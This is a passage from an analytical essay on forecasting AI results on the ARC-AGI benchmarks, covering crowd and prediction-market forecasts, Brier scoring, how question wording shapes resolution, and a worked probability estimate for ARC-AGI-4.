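Agreement between forecasts can also be misleading when they rely on the same data. In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks favour some kind of model, forecasts based on them will share that bias, and their agreement will be weak evidence that they are right.

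### From a forecast score to a forecast ability

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that next year's best model will have some ability *A*, such as planning a laboratory study on an unfamiliar question. A score forecast contributes to it through

$$P(A)=\sum_{s}P(S=s)\,P(A\mid S=s).$$

Curve fitting gives the first factor, the probability of each score *s*. Estimating the second factor, the probability that a model with that score has the ability, requires data from models tested for both the score and the ability.

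The relationship between a benchmark score and general reasoning can change while the score keeps rising. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, which set the ARC-AGI-3 record in July, scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles, though the company has not explained the gain on ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster who fits a curve to ARC-AGI-3 scores cannot tell from the curve whether a gain came from such training or from better general reasoning.

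New record scores also lie outside the range where anyone has checked the relationship. At the end of July, a forecaster with a perfect curve would have known that a model would score 62.7% in September. To conclude that this model could plan the laboratory study, the forecaster would have needed to know how models with similar scores had done at that work, but no model had yet scored above 31% with the Standard harness.

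## Forecasts by people and how to pose the question

People can account for an upcoming model or a planned change to a test's rules, which a curve fitted to past scores can't do. Since 2024, some have made dated forecasts of ARC results. Few people took part, their errors went in both directions, and the wording of a question sometimes mattered more than the forecast.

### Crowds and play-money markets

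Three websites hold most of the public forecasts on ARC. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) pools its users' predictions about ARC-AGI-1 into one distribution of dates. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) does the same for the winning score in the 2025 contest, with eight bands to choose from. On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Two of its markets are Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* and Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*

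| Date of forecast | Event | People | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | 12 | median 7 August 2025 | December 2024 at $4,500 a task; by December 2025 at $11.64 |
| November 2025 | winning score in the 2025 contest | 17 | 54% for the band 20–30% | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Grand Prize claimed before 2027 | 70 | 55% | December 2026 |
| February 2026 | Grand Prize claimed before 2027 | 75 | 46% | December 2026 |
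| June 2026 | 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 | 26 | 52% | September 2026 |

OpenAI's o3 preview had already scored 87.5% when the 12 Metaculus forecasters gave their median of August 2025, so they evidently did not count such an expensive run. If it did count, the event had already happened when they made the forecast. If only affordable systems counted, their median was up to four months too early, well within the range they gave (the middle half of their distribution ran from February 2025 to March 2026).

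The forecast on the 2025 contest looks the most accurate, but it was also the easiest. The question closed as the contest ended, and a running leaderboard had shown the teams' scores on the semi-private tasks for months. By then the forecasters mostly had to estimate how far the private score would differ from the leaderboard. The 17 people made 50 forecasts in total, whereas the site's older questions average 154 people and 458 forecasts each.

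ARC-AGI-3 was harder for the Manifold traders to forecast. On 17 June 2026, when the best verified score was 1.5%, they gave even odds that a model would reach 50% by about the end of December. GPT-6 Astra did so on 3 September, nearly four months earlier. The traders were still closer than a logistic curve through the two records available in June, which reached 50% in mid-February 2027. They also gave a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% before July, only two weeks away. That was far too high, but a trader who corrects such an error wins very little play money.

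### Scoring a forecast with several possible answers

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. If *p*ₖ is the probability of answer *k*, and *o*ₖ is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others, the score is

$$B=\sum_{k}(p_k-o_k)^2.$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who is certain of a wrong answer scores 2. For the 2025 contest, the crowd gave 54% to the right band, 28% to the band above it (30–45%) and 13% to the band below it (15–20%). One of the other bands got 2% and the remaining four got 1% each. (The rounded figures add up to 101%, which hardly affects the result.) The score is

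$$(1-0.54)^2+0.28^2+0.13^2+0.02^2+4\times 0.01^2\approx 0.31.$$

Someone with no information who gave each of the eight bands 12.5% would have scored 0.875. The crowd clearly had some useful information, but it was also lucky. If its probabilities had been exactly right, its average score would have been about 0.6, because the most likely band would have come true only about half the time. If the winner had scored 31%, the same forecast would have received a score of 0.83.

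The winning NVARC model averaged 28.96% when Nguyen and Trinh reran it on the semi-private tasks. If the variation they measured between identical runs applies here, about three in ten runs would score above 30%.

The plain Brier score also ignores the order of the bands. It penalises a 28% probability on the band next to the correct one as heavily as the same probability on "85% or higher". A variant for ordered answers takes each boundary between bands, scores the forecast of whether the answer falls above or below it, and averages the results. On this variant, the crowd scores about 0.035 and the uninformed forecaster about 0.20.

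For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the Brier score is 2(1 − *p*)². The Manifold forecasts of 55%, 46% and 52% in the table therefore score 0.41, 0.58 and 0.46, while a trader who always gives 50% scores 0.50. These markets were hardly more informative than a coin toss, although a probability near 50% isn't a mistake if the outcome was uncertain. Checking whether events that people rate at 50% happen about half the time requires dozens of separate questions. On the page for *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That figure covers all its markets, and most of the trading on the site is unrelated to ARC.

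### Forecasts by the people who make the tests

In 2024 Patel asked Chollet why one shouldn't expect the best language model to saturate ARC within a year. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* records that Chollet called this an empirical question but doubted that larger language models would solve the test, saying that such methods had plateaued. Chollet was right about base models, which still scored near 5% when the o3 preview came out that December. Whether he was wrong about language models depends on whether o3 counts as one or as a new kind of system. The forecast can't be scored because he gave no probability or date.

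After the o3 result, Knoop and Chollet (2025), in *ARC Prize Foundation*, called the prize "undefeated" and said that new ideas were still needed. A year later, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the accuracy needed for the Grand Prize was now mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required new science. Chen's winning score eleven months later supports the claim about accuracy, as does Frieder's finding that no single component explained a similar result. The claim about efficiency is less well supported, because Chen worked within the contest's limits on hardware and time.

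The same report from January 2026 described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as being in "the realm of science fiction". By the end of October, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Chollet and colleagues could reply that refuting an existing conjecture does not create a new paradigm, and they had given no criterion for deciding this. But in September ARC Prize was already working out how to test for open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), so it evidently no longer considered these subjects remote.

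ARC Prize was more clearly wrong in expecting action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. Astra's result disproved this less than six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched. To its credit, the foundation published the failed expectation itself, but only after the result and without saying how confident it had been.

Sceptics outside the foundation did somewhat better, partly by making safer forecasts. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively predicted that at least one prominent forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would miss its deadline before anyone solved ARC-AGI-2. Elon Musk had predicted AGI in 2025, and on 5 December 2025 the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54%, according to ARC Prize. The post's forecast came true, but this was very likely because only one prominent prediction had to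 fail. If ten independent predictions each have a 50% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.9%.

### Optimists and their errors

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has published numerical forecasts and scored them afterwards. In December 2024, Cotra predicted scores on several benchmarks for the end of 2025 and was too optimistic about almost all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the top score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after Cotra registered the prediction. Cotra also expected the combined annual revenue of the leading AI companies to reach $17 billion, but the survey's organisers put the actual figure at $30.5 billion.

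Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviews these forecasts as of 13 August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, nobody had seen an AI organise a wedding, and only producing a research paper fit for a top journal was arguably done. AI systems had found the mathematics for such a paper but might not have been able to write it up.

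Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, but the number of tasks completed is weaker evidence for a speedup that large. Cotra gave each of the five easier tasks an 80% chance of being completed by December, which implies about four by then, so three by mid-August is only slightly ahead of schedule. The evidence for faster progress comes mostly from mathematics. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 had predicted faster progress than occurred, so always moving the dates earlier would not reliably correct Cotra's forecasts.

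Some traders went wrong because they had missed the news. Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* had a deadline of the end of March 2026. With 43 days left, an automated trading account put the chance below 5%, arguing that there was "no credible path from 54% to 90%". Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 84.6%, and the account raised its estimate to about 40% after another trader pointed this out. A different trader expected GPT-5.3 to pass 90% within the week. On 24 March the price was still 18%. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July, after the deadline.

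AI models don't yet avoid these problems. Wu and colleagues had six models predict when particular scientific advances would appear, and all six predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. Part of this error may come from the choice of questions, since the collection includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026. For example, a forecaster whose information ends in August 2025 might rightly believe that an advance is equally likely in each of the next 24 months. The best single guess is then month 12. But only advances from the first seven months can enter the collection, so the forecaster will look about eight months late even though the belief was correct. The record on ARC has a similar bias. Forecasts about thresholds that models have reached are the easiest to check, and they are also the ones where people who expected slow progress look worst.

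### How wording decides the outcome

The o3 preview passed 85% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024, but the Manifold market on that threshold resolved "no" for 2024 because its creator had excluded runs that cost much more than $10,000. A cheaper run of o3 had reached 83%, two percentage points short, so traders who had correctly foreseen the size of the advance still lost their bets.

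A cost limit can also be hidden in the source used to resolve a question. The Manifold question about 50% on ARC-AGI-3 resolves by ARC Prize's official *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which in June 2026 carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. Each of Astra's runs in September cost more than $17,000, so applying the note strictly would have excluded them all. ARC Prize instead announced that it would list results from both harnesses, and anyone who had bet in June based on the note could reasonably have complained.

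The choice of tasks matters even more. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported about 99% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, while the verified record on the semi-private games was 7.78%. A question about "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" would have had two defensible answers about 91 points apart. The harness can matter nearly as much. A model passed 90% on the semi-private games in September with the Provider Adapter, but none had done so with the Standard harness by early December.

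Even the word "model" caused a dispute. The company Confluence Labs had announced a score of 97.9% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 with a system built around Gemini, and was waiting for a test on hidden tasks. In late February the creator of the Manifold market on a 90% score decided to allow general-purpose software around a model but not software built for ARC. One trader protested that this changed the question after people had bet on it. Another argued that the distinction made little sense, because ordinary coding tools also run several copies of a model in parallel.

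ARC Prize changed the meaning of the ARC-AGI-3 question while it was open by revising the scoring rules in April 2026. The market's creator would have preferred to keep the original rules, but outsiders can't recalculate scores under them because the foundation doesn't publish game-by-game results. The foundation estimates that the change adds about half a point, so Astra's 62.7% would almost certainly have passed 50% under either set of rules. If the threshold had been close to the actual score, the change could have altered the outcome of the market.

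The Grand Prize market had two rules that could have conflicted. The main rule required a winning score of at least 85%, but under a later clause any payment of the prize would count if the organisers changed the threshold. For the contest's final year, ARC Prize decided to award the prize to the top score, however low. If the best team had reached only 70%, the answer would have been "no" under the main rule and "yes" under the later clause. The conflict did not arise because four teams passed 85%.

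### Why each version starts near zero

ARC Prize designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" and revises them as AI improves. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), ARC Prize plans yearly releases up to a fifth version, each aimed at the largest remaining gap between people and AI. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but AI will score low on each new version at first, however much it has improved in general. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored very differently on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, after the designers had changed which weaknesses the test targets.

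Building a benchmark from tasks a model failed can make its score rise later even if the model has not improved. In an extreme case, a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate puzzles, and the designers test it once on each and keep the roughly 500 it fails. Its score on the new benchmark starts at zero by construction, and on a second attempt it would score about 50%. ARC Prize does not select tasks this crudely, but any test that targets the failures of current models will include some failures that are easy to fix.

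Scores can also jump when many tasks share one obstacle. Suppose that to win each game, a model must work out the rules, which it does 90% of the time, and keep track of them over hundreds of moves, which it does 1% of the time. If the two are independent, it wins 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of its games. If its developer then raises the 1% to 95%, the model wins 86%, although it is no better at working out rules. If each game had its own obstacle, developers would have to remove them one by one, and the score would rise gradually.

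ARC-AGI-3 resembled the first pattern more than the second. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained the launch scores by saying that the benchmark "strips away their biggest advantages". Restoring one of those advantages, memory of earlier reasoning, nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. When scores on a new test are near zero, a forecaster should therefore look for what the failures have in common. If the common cause is the lack of something that a developer could supply within months, the low scores are weak evidence of how long the test will remain difficult.

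Because of this selection, leading models' scores on the day a new version launches are more interesting than their later scores. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Launch scores show whether the designers can still create such tasks, as they could in March 2026. A score of 40% on the day ARC-AGI-4 comes out would be more surprising than a score of 90% a year later.

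### Time from launch to near-saturation

How long each version lasted depends on which results count. The table uses 85%, the Grand Prize threshold, as a rough mark of near-saturation on hidden tasks.

| Version | Launch | Lenient reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 61 months (o3 preview, 87.5% at $4,500 a task) | 73 months (GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% at $11.64 a task) |
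| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 11 months (Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%) | at most 16 months (GPT-5.6, 92.5%) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 5 months (GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter, 99.9%) | more than 8 months (best score with the Standard harness 81.2%) |

On the lenient reading, the second version lasted less than a fifth as long as the first, and the third about half as long as the second. Three cases are too few to extrapolate from and predict that ARC-AGI-4 will last two or three months, particularly as the decline in the stricter column is much less regular.

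The three times are not independent either. ARC-AGI-1 received relatively little attention in its first years, and much of the decline is due to reasoning models, which arrived late in the first version's run and shortened the second's. If the order is ignored and 61, 11 and 5 months are treated as random draws from a single lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve), the typical time is 15 months. The 80% prediction interval for a fourth version is then about one month to 20 years. A forecaster who wants a narrower range has to use knowledge of how AI is developing.

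### A forecast for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. The two previous versions both came out in the last week of March. To keep a delay from affecting the forecast, the question should run for a fixed time after the launch:

> Within 12 months of releasing ARC-AGI-4, will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 85% on its semi-private tasks for a commercially available model, at any cost, in an official setup that adds nothing beyond the developer's general-purpose memory features?

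The question also needs rules for changes to the scoring. If the foundation changes the scoring and publishes results under both systems, the original system counts. Otherwise, the current system counts. The question is void if ARC-AGI-4 does not appear in 2027 or if its results have no fixed maximum. The second condition may well matter, because the foundation wants to test whether AI can produce new ideas, and such a test may not have a natural maximum score.

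The base rate comes from the earlier versions. ARC-AGI-3 met the equivalent condition within a year, ARC-AGI-1 did not, and Gemini 3 Deep Think missed it on ARC-AGI-2 by 0.4 points. With so few cases, it is safer to use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For *s* successes in *n* cases, it gives

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}=\frac{1+1}{3+2}=40\%.$$

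If the threshold were 80% instead of 85%, ARC-AGI-2 would count as a success and the base rate would be 60%. The starting point is therefore around even odds.

Some developments favour a faster result than the base rate implies. ARC-AGI-1 was not beaten within a year, but that was in 2020, when language models could hardly attempt the puzzles. More people also work on these tests now. The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries, and the two contests of 2026 drew 98,208. Case and Danger have already sketched how to extend their program to ARC-AGI-4, months before its release. However, the designers have studied how ARC-AGI-3 was beaten and will try to avoid another obstacle that developers can remove so quickly. They are also aiming at something that current systems may lack.

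How much this matters depends on the format. If each task has an answer that a program can check, ARC-AGI-4 will suit the methods that have worked so far, and 65% seems a fair estimate. If the test rewards originality in some more open way, 20% seems generous. With a 60% chance of the checkable format, the overall probability is

$$0.6\times 0.65+0.4\times 0.20=47\%.$$

Reversing the chances of the two formats gives 38%, and raising the chance of the checkable format to 80% gives 56%. Because these inputs are judgements, the result is best treated as "about even". Once the foundation publishes the format, the forecaster can drop one of the two cases, which will change the forecast more than refining the base rate would.

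The probability that a high score would show reasoning beyond the training data is a separate matter, and it needs its own test. For example, one could define the ability as beating the median person on a secret set of unfamiliar tasks that other designers create after the model's release. Suppose the forecaster gives the best models of early 2028 a 50% chance of having it. Suppose also that models with the ability would have a 64% chance of reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-4, and that models without it would still have a 30% chance, through heavy practice on similar tasks. The overall chance of a high score is then 47%, as before, and

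$$P(\text{ability}\mid\text{high score})=\frac{0.5\times0.64}{0.5\times0.64+0.5\times0.30}=68\%.$$

A high score would raise the forecaster's confidence from 50% to 68%, and the lack of one would lower it to 34%. The chance of both a high score and the ability is only 32%. Someone who reports the 47% chance of a high score as the probability that AI will "reason about new problems" overstates it by half.

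A question that counted only models already on sale when ARC Prize first described the new format would reveal more about the ability, since their developers could not have trained them on imitations of it. Such models would seldom reach 85% within a year. If the chance is 20% for models with the ability and 3% for those without it, a forecaster who is 50% confident that models have the ability would give the event a probability of 11.5%, and seeing it happen would raise that confidence to 87%. ARC-AGI-3 offers a partial precedent. Claude Opus 4.6 was on sale before the full set of public games appeared, and it scored 42.4% on them with the PRO-LONG harness. That is well short of 85%, but preparation for those games can explain less of this score than of any score from the autumn.
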